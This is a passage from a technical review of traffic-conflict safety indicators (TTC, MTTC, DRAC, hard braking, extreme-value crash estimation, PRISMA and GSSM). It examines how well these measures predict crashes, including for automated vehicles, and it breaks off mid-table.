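Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, accept that a very low TTC signals real danger, but argue that researchers don't agree on what values between about 1.0 and 2.5 s mean. Countless encounters with a TTC below 1.5 s end safely, they say. The relationship between conflict counts and crash counts changes with the setting, the threshold and the study design. They conclude that such indicators can rank encounters by severity but cannot give the absolute risk of a crash. He et al. set no fixed threshold in their study because, depending on the driver, a TTC of 3 s may end in a crash and one of 1 s may not.

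A TTC limit can be useful even if many encounters below it end safely. If crashes are rare, most conflicts must end safely under any useful definition, and the 1.5 s limit could still identify encounters a thousand times more dangerous than ordinary driving. A more serious objection is that the same TTC can mean different things in different settings, but the algebra of the cut-in rule explains part of this variation. A TTC of 2 s needs braking at 1.25 m/s² when the closing speed is 5 m/s, and at 5 m/s² when it is 20 m/s. Reporting the closing speed along with TTC removes that ambiguity. How quickly the driver will react still cannot be calculated from the motion of the vehicles. Some researchers now set thresholds with extreme value statistics, or fit them to recorded crashes and near-crashes, instead of borrowing existing limits.

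### Limits for people and limits for machines

The reaction time is the main reason to doubt that a human threshold suits an automated vehicle. If a follower waits τ seconds and then brakes at a constant rate, the rate it needs is

Δv/(2·(TTC − τ)).

With a TTC of 1.5 s and a closing speed of 10 m/s, a driver who starts braking after 0.92 s, the delay that He and colleagues assume, has to brake at 8.6 m/s² to avoid a collision and will probably crash. A system that starts braking after 0.35 s, the delay in Regulation 157, needs only 4.3 m/s². Subtracting the 0.57 s difference from the human's TTC limit keeps the braking demand equal at every closing speed, so a limit of 1.5 s for a person corresponds to about 0.9 s for the system.

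Using a lower limit because the system can brake late would shift risk onto the traffic behind. If the system brakes at 6 m/s² and the car behind follows at a time gap of 0.8 s, a driver who reacts in 0.92 s and brakes equally hard will run into it. UN Regulation 157 accounts for following traffic when the automated car itself changes lane. The car must not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3.0 m/s², half the rate in the cut-in rule. The calculation allows the other driver a delay of 0.4 s if the system has had the approaching car in view for at least a second, and 1.4 s if not. The gap must also never fall below the distance the automated car covers in one second. For a system at 100 km/h and a driver approaching at 130 km/h, the approaching car closes 3.3 m during the shorter delay and 11.6 m while braking. Adding the minimum gap of 27.8 m, the system needs 42.7 m before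 it pulls out. In an emergency lane change towards a safe stopping place, the braking limit rises to 3.7 m/s².

Occupants who feel unsafe may take over control of an automated vehicle unnecessarily, so the 4 s comfort limit may matter even when the vehicle could easily stop from a TTC of 1 s.

The ratio of crashes to conflicts may also not apply to automated vehicles, because researchers estimated it from human drivers. People turn a conflict into a crash when they look away, react late or brake too gently. An automated vehicle fails in other ways, for instance by not detecting an object at all. It may have many encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 s that carry little risk because it reacts quickly, and a few crashes with no preceding conflict in its records because it never measured the gap to the object it hit.

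## The Ann Arbor connected-vehicle study: the three indicators against crash records

If the indicators track danger, roads where cars record worse values should also have more crashes. A 2018 study by He et al. tested this for TTC, MTTC and DRAC, using data from instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and crash records from the surrounding county. MTTC matched the records best, but none of the three matched them well, and the indicators may have reflected how busy the roads were rather than how dangerous.

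### From single readings to road links

The cars were part of the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a trial of vehicles that send each other their speed and position by radio. Most of the roughly 2,800 vehicles only broadcast their own motion. He and colleagues used two months of records from about 100 cars that also had a forward sensor, which measured the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead.

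At each reading, ten times a second, the researchers calculated the three indicators for the closest vehicle in the car's path, ignoring anything more than 250 m ahead or 3 m to the side. The sensor did not measure that vehicle's acceleration, so they derived it from the change in its speed between successive readings, which magnifies the effect of sensor error on MTTC.

They then grouped the readings into trips, each being one passage of one car along one link of the road network. For each trip they recorded how long the indicator had a value and the most dangerous value it reached, which is the lowest TTC or MTTC or the highest DRAC. They averaged the durations over all trips on a link and took the most dangerous value from any trip as the link's extreme value. For example, if one car closes on its leader for 2 s and reaches a TTC of 4 s, and another closes for 1 s and reaches 6 s, the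 link gets a duration of 1.5 s and an extreme value of 4 s. The resulting dataset had 2,772 links with an average length of 352 m.

He and colleagues thought that no single threshold suits every driver, so they kept every value and used regression to estimate the relationship. But they accepted a predicted collision only if it would happen before the car reached the end of the link, which capped TTC and MTTC at the link's length divided by the car's speed. At 15 m/s the cap is about 23 s on a link of average length and 2.3 s on the shortest link, which was 35 m long. Short links can therefore produce only small values, even in calm traffic.

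The county recorded 17,103 rear-end crashes from 2011 to 2015. He and colleagues removed those within 75 feet (23 m) of an intersection and assigned the rest to links.

### Fitting a model to crash counts

Crash counts on a link are usually small, and they vary by chance. A link with a true rate of four crashes in five years will usually record between zero and eight in that time. The Poisson distribution describes this variation, with a variance equal to the average. Real crash counts vary more than that because links that look alike in the data differ in unmeasured ways. Negative binomial regression adds a parameter for the extra variation and is the standard tool for crash counts.

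The regression predicts the logarithm of a link's expected crash count as a weighted sum of the link's characteristics. One more unit of a characteristic with coefficient b therefore multiplies the expected count by e^b. He and colleagues fitted one regression for each indicator, using the indicator's duration and extreme value, the cars' average speed, the time they spent braking, and the link's length.

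They compared the regressions with two measures of fit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) falls as a model makes the observed counts more probable and rises with each parameter it fits, so lower is better. All three regressions have the same number of parameters, so that penalty doesn't affect the comparison. McFadden's pseudo R-squared is not the percentage of variance explained, but a measure that is zero for a model that does no better than assigning every link the same expected count and rises towards one as the fit improves.

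| | TTC | MTTC | DRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for duration | 0.222 | 0.147 | 0.063 |
| Change in expected crashes per extra second | +25% | +16% | +7% |
| Coefficient for extreme value | −0.100 | −0.518 | 0.000004 |
| Change in expected crashes per extra second (TTC, MTTC) or m/s² (DRAC) | −10% | −40% | +0.0004% |
| AIC | 9,629.9 | 9,556.7 | 9,715.2 |
| Pseudo R-squared | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.054 |

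All six coefficients are statistically significant and have the expected sign. Links where cars spend longer closing on their leaders have more crashes, and links where the lowest TTC or MTTC is higher have fewer.

A link's lowest MTTC has the strongest effect. The regression predicts 2.8 times as many crashes on a link whose lowest MTTC is 1 s as on an otherwise identical link where it is 3 s. The same difference in TTC gives a ratio of only 1.2. Part of the contrast arises because a second is a proportionally larger step in MTTC, as a link's lowest MTTC averaged 1.86 s and its lowest TTC 3.43 s. MTTC also had a value for more than twice as long per trip, 1.22 s against 0.56 s.

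The coefficient for the highest DRAC is close to zero. DRAC would have to rise by about 2,500 m/s² to add one percent to the expected crashes, and no car can brake at much more than 10 m/s². The likely cause is the study's unusual DRAC formula. For the earlier pair of vehicles travelling at 20 and 14 m/s, it gives 10,200 m/s² at a gap of 18.41 m. A few readings that large would dominate the highest values for the links. DRAC ranked last, but this is weak evidence against the standard formula, which the study did not test.

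### How far MTTC's lead goes

MTTC's AIC is 73 points lower than TTC's and 159 lower than DRAC's. Analysts usually treat a difference of ten as strong evidence, so MTTC's lead on these links is unlikely to be due to chance. But the lead is very small. On average, the MTTC regression gives each link's actual crash count a probability 1.3 percent higher than the TTC regression does. Over 2,772 links this adds up to a clear difference in AIC, although neither regression predicts a given link's crashes well. He and colleagues call MTTC the most statistically significant of the three indicators, but because the pseudo R-squared values are low, they decline to say with confidence which is the best safety measure.

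Even 0.075 overstates what MTTC contributes, because it is the fit of the whole regression, which also includes speed, braking time and link length. He and colleagues do not report a regression without any indicator, which would have shown how much the indicators add. When they replaced average speed with the amount by which cars exceeded the speed limit, the indicators stopped being significant. They estimated many of the limits from road type, so this substitute may have been a poor variable, but a robust relationship should survive such a change.

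The more serious gap is traffic volume. Published counts covered only state highways, and He and colleagues dropped volume from the regressions after it was not significant. Yet both of their summaries of an indicator, its duration and its extreme value, probably depend on volume. Duration is longer where a car more often has another one close ahead. The extreme value depends on how many trips the sample cars made. Suppose that on every link, one trip in a hundred produces an MTTC below 1 s. A link with ten trips has about a 10 percent chance of showing such a value, and a link with 500 trips is almost certain to show one. The second link will look more dangerous, and if it is also the busier road, it will have more crashes.

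This could even explain why MTTC ranked first. Two cars in a steady queue have no TTC when their speeds match, but a slight difference in acceleration, real or due to sensor error, gives them an MTTC. MTTC may therefore be a better measure of how much traffic a link carries without necessarily being a better measure of danger.

The sample was also small. All the indicator values came from about 100 cars over two months, while the crashes involved anyone who drove in the county over five years. A link's crash count also differs from the risk of a single encounter. For example, a hidden driveway might cause both hard braking one day and a crash between different drivers two years later. The 40 percent figure therefore does not mean that one more second of MTTC cuts the risk of an encounter by 40 percent, which is how a learned driving system would use it.

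### Simulated conflicts at 83 intersections

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) had compared conflicts with traffic volume ten years earlier. For FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), Gettman and three colleagues modeled 83 four-way intersections with traffic lights in British Columbia and simulated the morning peak hour at each one five times. Their software searched the simulated movements for conflicts, defined as encounters with a TTC of 1.5 s or less. They then compared the number of conflicts with at least three years of insurance claims.

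The average intersection had 56 conflicts per simulated hour and 38 crashes a year. The best-fitting curve was

crashes per year = 0.119 × (conflicts per hour)^1.419

which gives 36 crashes for 56 conflicts, and 2.7 times as many crashes for twice the conflicts. Its R-squared was 0.41. (That figure comes from a different formula from the pseudo R-squared in Ann Arbor, so the two are not comparable.) A regression that used only the daily traffic on the two roads reached 0.68. Volume also did better at putting the intersections in order of their crashes, as the rank correlations show, where 1 is a perfect match:

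| Type of crash | Ranking by simulated conflicts | Ranking by traffic volume |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.463 | 0.788 |
| Rear-end | 0.473 | 0.798 |
| Lane-change | 0.469 | 0.712 |
| Crossing | too few conflicts | 0.499 |

Gettman and his colleagues then looked for intersections with more crashes or conflicts than their traffic would predict. They found 20 with excess crashes and 12 with excess conflicts, and only one intersection was on both lists. Two lists of those lengths drawn at random from the 83 sites would share about three. When they ranked intersections by how far each exceeded its prediction, the correlation between the crash and conflict rankings was 0.001. Conflicts and crashes were correlated across the sites, but apparently only because both rise with traffic.

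The simulation may be more at fault than TTC. Simulated cars sometimes drove through one another, and the team had to delete those events. Crossing conflicts made up only 0.2 percent of simulated conflicts, while crossing crashes made up 20 percent of recorded crashes, partly because a second filter in the software removed encounters in which a turning driver gave up and waited. The morning peak is also a poor guide to daily traffic, which ranged from 20 to 51 times the peak-hour volume.

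Random variation in crash counts also limits how well any indicator can match them. FHWA gives the example of 84 intersections that all have the same true rate of four crashes a year. After three years, most would have recorded between 5 and 19 crashes, and no indicator could predict which ones would record 19, because the differences are due to chance.

A smaller simulation study, *Comparing Simulated Road Safety Performance to Observed Crash Frequency at Signalized Intersections* (Souza, Sasaki and Cunto, 2011), gave a similar result about traffic. It modelled three intersections in Fortaleza, Brazil, and counted conflicts with the usual limits of 1.5 s for TTC and 3.35 m/s² for DRAC. Both indicators ranked the three sites in the right order. Rear-end crashes at the sites fell from 81 in the morning peak to 35 in the next two hours, but simulated conflicts fell by only 9 percent for TTC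 and 8 percent for DRAC, roughly in line with the traffic, so the simulated drivers lacked whatever made the peak so much more dangerous.

Other studies have found better agreement with crash records. Yang and colleagues cite 1993 work on an American interstate in which simulated rear-end conflict rates correlated at 0.95 with rear-end crash rates, though at only eight ramps. Their own test of MTTC on the New Jersey Turnpike also reproduced when and where crashes clustered. They used a high threshold of 4 s, reasoning that simulated drivers are never distracted and so rarely get into dangerous situations.

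### Hard braking on real roads

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that avoids simulation and accounts for traffic volume, but it replaces the three indicators with a simpler one, hard braking. It compares the rate per mile of hard-braking events, which Google collected from cars running Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 165,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Its regression is also negative binomial, but it scales each segment's expected crashes by the total distance driven there. It therefore tests whether segments with more hard braking have more crashes than their traffic would predict, a test that the simulated conflicts failed.

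Hard braking had a statistically significant association with crashes in both states, but the effect was much larger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23 against 0.02 in California. The regression uses the logarithm of the braking rate, so if that is a natural logarithm, doubling the rate goes with 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California. The California effect is significant mainly because the data there covered 100,000 road segments. Extremely high braking rates can still be a strong signal of crash risk. One short stretch of freeway near San Francisco Bay, where drivers joining from one freeway cross the path of those leaving for another, had a hard-braking rate over 70 times the California freeway average and more than 80 crashes in ten years.

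The braking data came from a single recent month, so the study can detect only hazards that last for years, such as a badly placed ramp. It also provides little direct evidence about DRAC, because hard-braking data record how drivers braked rather than how hard they needed to brake. A driver who needs to brake at 6 m/s² but crashes without braking appears in the crash records but not in the hard-braking rate.

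### Whether near-crashes and crashes share causes

*From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) describes an old dispute over how conflicts relate to crashes. One camp holds that conflicts turn into crashes when nobody takes evasive action, the other that conflicts and crashes are mutually exclusive events. The paper criticises both for not explaining what turns a near-crash into a crash.

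Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) set two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes. The two kinds of event must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must rise and fall together in different settings. The institute's recordings of 100 cars in everyday traffic, with 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, cast doubt on the first condition. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. The near-crash figure is partly a matter of definition, since an event normally counts as a near-crash because somebody took evasive action. The definition does not explain the low rate of reaction in crashes, but 14 crashes is a small sample.

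Near-crashes could be informative even if those figures are right. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation*, a 2023 paper on generating crash scenarios for simulation, argues that the leader can behave the same way, and so create the same danger, in a near-crash as in a crash. It argues that only the follower's response then separates the two, because a near-crash becomes a crash if the follower reacts more slowly or brakes less.

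The statistical evidence on whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes is mixed. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, found that the factors behind crashes and near-crashes were strongly related in frequency, but that adding near-crashes to the data made risky behaviour look less risky than crashes alone did. Because this bias always ran in the same direction, they still recommended using near-crashes when a study has too few crashes. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied extreme value statistics to the same 100 cars and found a "severe discrepancy" involving rear-striking near-crashes, in which the instrumented car almost hits the one ahead. TTC, MTTC and DRAC describe these encounters. A later Virginia Tech study, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*,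 supports using near-crashes as a substitute, specifically for events of high and moderate severity.

If the follower's attention determines whether a conflict becomes a crash, the ratio of crashes to conflicts should change with how attentive drivers are. Two roads could then have identical TTC, MTTC and DRAC records but different numbers of crashes, because more drivers on one of them were looking at their phones.

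## The Waymo sensor-data study: from low TTC to an estimate of crash probability

Researchers can also estimate crash risk from TTC without crash records by using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of rare events. They fit a curve to the lowest TTC values observed in near misses, then extend it to zero, where the vehicles touch, to estimate the probability of a crash. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this method to sensor recordings from Waymo's automated cars at six sites. They had no crash records to check the result against, and small changes in the fitted curve can make such an estimate many times larger or smaller.

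### Two ways to describe the extremes

In the block version of the method, researchers divide their observations into blocks, such as periods of 20 minutes, and keep only the lowest TTC from each. They then put a minus sign in front of it, because the standard formulas describe largest values. A TTC of 1.5 s becomes −1.5, and a crash lies at zero. If each block contains many independent observations, its extreme approximately follows the generalised extreme value distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual observations (under fairly mild conditions). The probability that a block's extreme is no higher than x is

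G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

where the location μ marks where typical extremes lie, the scale σ measures their spread, and the shape ξ controls how quickly the probability dies away. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail. A negative ξ gives a tail that stops at μ − σ/ξ, beyond which no value is possible.

The probability of a crash in one block is 1 − G(0). Multiplying it by the number of blocks in a year gives the expected number of crashes a year.

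The other version, peaks over a threshold, keeps every encounter with a TTC below some threshold u, so a block with three serious encounters contributes all three. Values past the threshold approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution, and the crash probability per encounter is

p·[1 + ξu/σ]^(−1/ξ)

where p is the share of encounters that pass the threshold. The shape ξ has the same meaning as before, but the scale σ takes a different value.

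### Choosing a threshold by looking for stability

The threshold u marks the point beyond which the Pareto formula fits. Unlike the 1.5 s limit of the Swedish technique, it doesn't require anyone to decide that an encounter at that value is dangerous. It has to be strict enough that ordinary encounters don't distort the fit, but lenient enough to leave sufficient encounters for an estimate.

Analysts usually choose the threshold from two plots. The first shows the average amount by which encounters go past each candidate threshold, which should follow a straight line wherever the Pareto formula holds. The second shows the distribution's estimated shape at each threshold, and analysts look for a range where it stays about the same. They take the most lenient threshold in that range because it keeps the most data. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid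 modeling for threshold estimation*, object that it is hard to judge by eye whether a plot is straight or flat. The alternative is a rule of thumb, such as taking the most extreme 10 or 12 percent of observations, which is no less arbitrary.

Yue and colleagues instead fit one distribution to ordinary conflicts and a Pareto distribution to extreme ones, and estimate the boundary between them together with the other parameters. They tested this on 11 hours of video from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, using post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and the next arriving there. The boundary still depends on the distribution assumed for ordinary conflicts. At the first intersection, its baseline value was 1.66 s with a normal distribution and 1.20 s with a logistic one, which has a similar bell shape. Yue and colleagues preferred a lognormal distribution,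 which fitted best and gave the most accurate crash estimates. The crash record used for that comparison is small and somewhat unclear, since the text gives a total of 43 rear-end crashes in three years but the breakdown by site adds up to 25.

Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, compared several tail models on the same data. They filmed a crosswalk in Athens for four hours, tried 12 thresholds on the lowest TTC of each pedestrian-vehicle encounter, and chose 1.013 s, which left 54 encounters. The Pareto fit gave 0.57 crashes a year, the block version 1.90, and a more flexible tail model 0.17. The recorded rate was 0.571, equivalent to four crashes in seven years.

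The match between 0.57 and 0.571 is not an independent check, because the factor that converts probabilities into yearly crashes appears to come from the recorded crashes. Kalantari and colleagues call this conversion anchor calibration. Dividing each yearly figure by its probability gives about 28 for all three models, and the Bayesian version of their Pareto fit has the same uncertainty interval as the crash record, from 0.156 to 1.463.

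### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose that the lowest TTC in each block, with its sign reversed, has a location of −2.0 s and a scale of 0.5 s. Zero then lies (0 + 2.0)/0.5 = 4 scale units above the location. With a shape of 0, the crash probability is 1 − exp(−e^(−4)), or 1.8 percent per block. With a shape of −0.1, the term in square brackets is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, its tenth power is 0.006, and the probability is 0.6 percent.

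| Shape | Blocks with a TTC below 1 s | Blocks with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.9% | 3.4% |
| 0 | 12.7% | 1.8% |
| −0.1 | 10.2% | 0.6% |
| −0.15 | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| −0.25 | 6.1% | 0 |

Out of 100 blocks, about 13 should contain a TTC below 1 s if the shape is 0, and about 9 if it is −0.15. Chance alone moves such a count by about three either way, so it would be hard to tell the two shapes apart from the data. Yet the crash probability differs by a factor of eight. At a site with 1,000 such blocks a year, the same near misses would be consistent with 18 crashes a year or with 2. At a shape of −0.25, the tail ends exactly at a TTC of zero, and a crash becomes impossible under the model.

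### Six sites in three cities

Anis and colleagues used recordings that Waymo's cars made in 2019. Each lasts 20 s, with ten readings a second of the position, speed, acceleration and heading of the vehicles around the car. They chose two stretches of road in each of San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and left out pedestrians and cyclists. Most of the vehicles had human drivers, so the study mainly measures the risk in traffic around the Waymo cars and provides little evidence of how safely the Waymo cars drive.

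#### A TTC for vehicles that turn

The study's TTC covers lane changes and turns as well as car-following. The study models each vehicle as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, and assumes constant acceleration and steering angle. It projects both paths forward from the vehicles' positions, headings and speeds, and draws a circle around each vehicle. TTC is the time until the circles first touch, or infinite if they never do. For two cars in line, this measure is closer to MTTC than to ordinary TTC because it includes acceleration.

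Circles are a crude outline for cars. A circle that encloses a car 4.8 m long and 2.1 m wide has a radius of 2.6 m, so the circles of two such cars driving side by side in lanes 3.5 m apart would overlap. Anis and colleagues kept encounters with a TTC between 0.1 and 3 s, and at four of the six sites the lowest value was exactly 0.1 s. At that TTC, a follower needs to brake at 5 m/s² for every 1 m/s of closing speed to avoid a collision. Vehicles that reached 0.1 s without crashing must have been closing very slowly or steering away from each other, or the circles made them look closer than they were.

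#### Each pair of vehicles as a block

A 20-second recording is too short to divide into blocks, so Anis and colleagues treated each pair of conflicting vehicles as a block and kept the pair's lowest TTC. This gave 422 values, between 45 and 108 per site, above the minimum of 30 recommended in earlier work. But the theory relies on many independent observations in each block, and readings of the same two vehicles a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. And because the study keeps only pairs with a TTC below 3 s, its crash probability is per near miss. Converting it to crashes per year requires knowing how often near misses happen.

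Because each site had so few values, the researchers used a hierarchical Bayesian model. A Bayesian model starts with a broad range of plausible parameter values and uses the data to narrow it, which gives a range for each parameter as well as a best estimate. A hierarchical model also assumes that the parameters of different sites are related, so data from other sites help estimate the parameters of a site with little data. The two sites in each city shared one model.

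Anis and colleagues also let the location and scale depend on covariates describing the encounter. They tried traffic volume, vehicle size, speed, acceleration, heading and steering angle, but kept only speed and acceleration in the final models. Vehicle size, heading and steering angle were not significant as covariates, and volume was too closely correlated with speed and acceleration. Heading and steering angle still affect the result, because the TTC calculation uses them.

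#### What the fitted curves imply

The simplest model for each city has no covariates and one set of parameters for both sites, so its best estimates can be substituted directly into the formula 1 − G(0).

| City | Pairs | Location | Scale | Shape | Implied crash probability per near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 153 | −2.499 | 0.429 | 0.299 | 3.4% |
| Phoenix | 106 | −1.466 | 0.813 | −0.546 | 0.05% |
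| Los Angeles | 163 | −1.885 | 0.734 | 0.020 | 7.9% |

These models show how the method behaves on real data, though they are not the study's preferred ones. The Los Angeles figure implies about 13 crashes among 163 near misses. The old Swedish estimate was on the order of one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts.

The Phoenix tail ends only 0.02 s beyond the point of contact, so the estimated crash probability depends on the third decimal place of the shape parameter. Rounding the parameter from −0.546 to −0.55 cuts the probability to a third of its value. The 95 percent interval for the shape parameter is −0.684 to −0.415. Over that interval, with the other parameters held fixed, the crash probability ranges from zero to 3.5 percent.

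Adding covariates improved the fit in every city, lowering the deviance information criterion (a Bayesian relative of AIC) by 29 points in San Francisco and 24 in each of the other two. But in Phoenix, with the same 106 pairs, it also changed the shape parameter from −0.55 to about 0.03, so the fitted tail went from bounded to unbounded.

The effect of speed also differed between cities. In Phoenix, each extra 1 m/s of either vehicle's speed moved the location parameter about 0.09 s closer to a crash. In San Francisco, a higher speed of one of the vehicles moved it slightly away. A model fitted in one city would therefore misjudge encounters in another.

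#### The check against near misses

Waymo removed places, dates and times from the data to protect privacy, so Anis and colleagues could not match the sites to crash records. Instead, they fitted the model on one part of the data and compared its predictions with the number of near misses in the other. The table adds up their results for the six sites.

| TTC below | Predicted near misses | Observed near misses | Predicted ÷ observed |
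|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 83 | 76 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 s | 49 | 38 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 s | 22 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 2 | 2.4 |

The model predicts the number of milder near misses reasonably well, although it predicts too few at the busier Los Angeles site. It increasingly overpredicts as TTC falls, and it has to extrapolate in that direction to estimate crash probability. The last ratio is based on two events and could be due to chance. Even a perfect match at 0.2 s would not test the extrapolation from there to zero.

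### Later work on automated vehicles

Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), who also worked on the Waymo study, continued the work in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*. They analysed 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, using recordings from the Argoverse 2 collection, which also come from automated cars. They replaced the circles with rectangles of each vehicle's real size and added near misses with kerbs and medians.

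The shape parameter was negative in every fit, so each fitted tail has a limit. For pairs of vehicles at intersections, that limit is a TTC of about 1.1 s when all covariates are zero. The estimated crash probability is then exactly zero unless a high relative speed or a short distance shifts the curve. The three authors describe their estimate as a measure of extreme conflict risk and warn against reading it as a prediction of observed crashes. Argoverse 2 deliberately over-represents unusual and busy moments, so the estimated risk applies to those moments and not to average driving on the boulevard.

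Other researchers have combined extreme value theory with machine learning. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) joins the block version to a graph attention network, a neural network for data about linked objects. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) predicts how often crashes occur by applying peaks over a threshold to the TTC of conflicts in a traffic simulation based on machine learning. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) groups the Waymo and Miami studies as a pipeline from recorded movements to short-term crash risk. It points out that these studies produce a statistical estimate, whereas a vehicle's control system needs an objective or a constraint.

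### Do near misses and crashes lie on one scale?

Extending the curve to zero assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the same events as near misses. This holds in one sense, because TTC passes through every small value on its way to zero when a follower runs into its leader. But the curve describes how often each value is the lowest TTC in an encounter, which depends on what keeps TTC from falling further.

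In another invented case, attentive drivers always brake before TTC falls to 0.5 s, but in one near miss out of 50,000 the driver is looking at a phone and does not brake at all. A sample of 400 near misses will almost certainly contain only attentive drivers. The best fit to that sample has a tail that ends at 0.5 s and a crash probability of zero. A slightly worse fit, with a shape parameter near zero, could give a crash probability of several percent. The true probability is 0.002 percent, but the sample contains no evidence for that figure.

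The negative shape parameters in Miami, Surrey and the first Phoenix model are at least compatible with this picture. Anis, Zhou and Lord interpret the end of the tail as a limit on severity set by the road layout and drivers' ability to respond. If that limit is below the severity of a collision, crashes come from drivers who failed to respond, and a sample of successful responses contains no information about how many such drivers there are. The 100-car recordings, in which drivers reacted far more often in near-crashes than in crashes, also suggest this.

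However, De Gelder and colleagues write that researchers have used the method successfully to predict crash frequency, and *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites studies in which it outperformed regression models. These successes are in predicting total crashes at a place over a period. If a steady share of drivers is distracted, busier places will have more near misses and more crashes, so extrapolating from near misses can give roughly the right total without describing how any single crash happens. An accurate total is not enough for a system that has to judge the encounter in front of it.

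De Gelder and colleagues add three objections. The estimate may inherit the indicator's assumptions, such as constant speed. A fixed distribution for the extremes is justified only with a lot of data. The fitted curve does not account for changes in driver behavior, which matters if an automated system replaces the driver.

### PRISMA: simulating how the encounter could continue

PRISMA, the method that de Gelder and colleagues propose instead, estimates a crash probability without fitting a tail. It starts from the present situation, simulates many ways in which it could continue, and counts how many end in a crash. Their main example, a follower and a leader in one lane, works as follows:

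1. Four numbers describe the situation: the speeds of both vehicles, the leader's acceleration, and the logarithm of the gap.
2. A statistical model generates possible speeds of the leader over the next 5 s. The researchers built it from 18,182 encounters in the Next Generation Simulation recordings, so it reflects what leaders in similar situations went on to do.
3. A standard car-following model drives the follower, with a randomly drawn reaction time (0.92 s on average) and maximum braking rate (9.7 m/s² on average).
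4. The researchers run the simulations in advance for about 10,000 situations. A car on the road then takes a weighted average of the results for the situations most like its own.

PRISMA gives a crash probability of about 14 percent for a follower travelling at 25 m/s, 20 m behind a leader at a steady 12 m/s. TTC is 1.5 s, which would be borderline under the Swedish limit, and the standard DRAC is 4.2 m/s².

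The 14 percent depends heavily on how the simulated driver and leader behave. An earlier measure by Wang and Stamatiadis assumes that the leader keeps its speed and that the follower brakes as hard as it can after its reaction time. With the average braking rate, the follower must react within 0.87 s to avoid a crash. About half of the assumed drivers are slower than that, so the measure gives the same encounter a crash probability of roughly 50 percent. PRISMA reproduces the earlier measure with the same assumptions, so the assumptions account for most of the gap.

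Sampling error also affects the estimated crash probabilities. De Gelder and colleagues run at least ten simulations per situation and add more until the variance of the estimate falls below 0.1. The variance of a proportion from ten runs is never more than 0.025, so ten runs always suffice. For a true probability of 14 percent, ten runs give a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Smoothing and averaging over neighbouring situations reduce the error, and a stricter limit would reduce it further but require more computing.

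De Gelder and colleagues found that, as expected, the estimated crash probability nearly always rose with closing speed and with the follower's speed and reaction time, and fell with a longer gap or stronger brakes. They do not claim to have shown that the probabilities are accurate, because they know of no objective measure of risk to compare them with. In one test scenario the estimate rose almost to 1, although the follower braked in time and never came closer than 5.4 m.

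Unlike a fitted tail, PRISMA can include drivers who respond late if it is given the right distribution of reaction times. In the example's distribution, only about 0.3 percent of reactions are slower than 2 s, so it includes few drivers who are looking at a phone. Developers can also replace the human driver with a model of an automated system to estimate that system's crash probability. If the model assumes that the system always detects the vehicle ahead, the estimate leaves out crashes in which detection fails.

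## The SHRP2 test: TTC against a learned risk measure on real crashes and near-crashes

The naturalistic driving study of the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2) recorded American drivers on a much larger scale than the 100-car study, and its recordings of crashes and near-crashes let researchers check TTC against individual events. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) used 2,591 of these events (110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes) to compare TTC with a measure learned from data, the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM). GSSM distinguished dangerous from safe situations better than TTC did, especially when few dangerous events could be missed. The test did not include DRAC or MTTC. Evidence on DRAC is available from the older 100-car recordings, but those lack the accelerations that MTTC needs.

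### Risk as an unusually small gap

TTC divides the gap by the closing speed, whereas GSSM compares the gap with those that drivers usually keep in the same situation. GSSM learns these usual gaps from driving recordings, because a 12 m gap is ample in a slow queue but dangerously short on a motorway.

Its basic version describes a situation by the sizes and speeds of the two vehicles, their closing speed, the other vehicle's heading and the direction in which it lies. From these numbers a neural network works out a probability distribution for the gap. The distribution is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve, with centre μ and spread σ. The share of ordinary gaps smaller than an actual gap s is then

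F(s) = Φ((ln s − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The risk score is 1 − F(s), which approaches one as the gap shrinks.

GSSM grew out of *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, the 2024 paper by Jiao and colleagues, which turns the same share into a measure of intensity. The chance that n ordinary encounters in the same situation would all have a larger gap than s is (1 − F(s))^n. This idea comes from extreme value theory. The intensity is the value of n at which that chance falls to one half:

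n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − F(s)).

As an invented example, suppose drivers travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway keep a median gap of 30 m, with a spread σ of 0.5.

| Actual gap | Share of ordinary gaps that are smaller | Intensity n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 50% | 1 |
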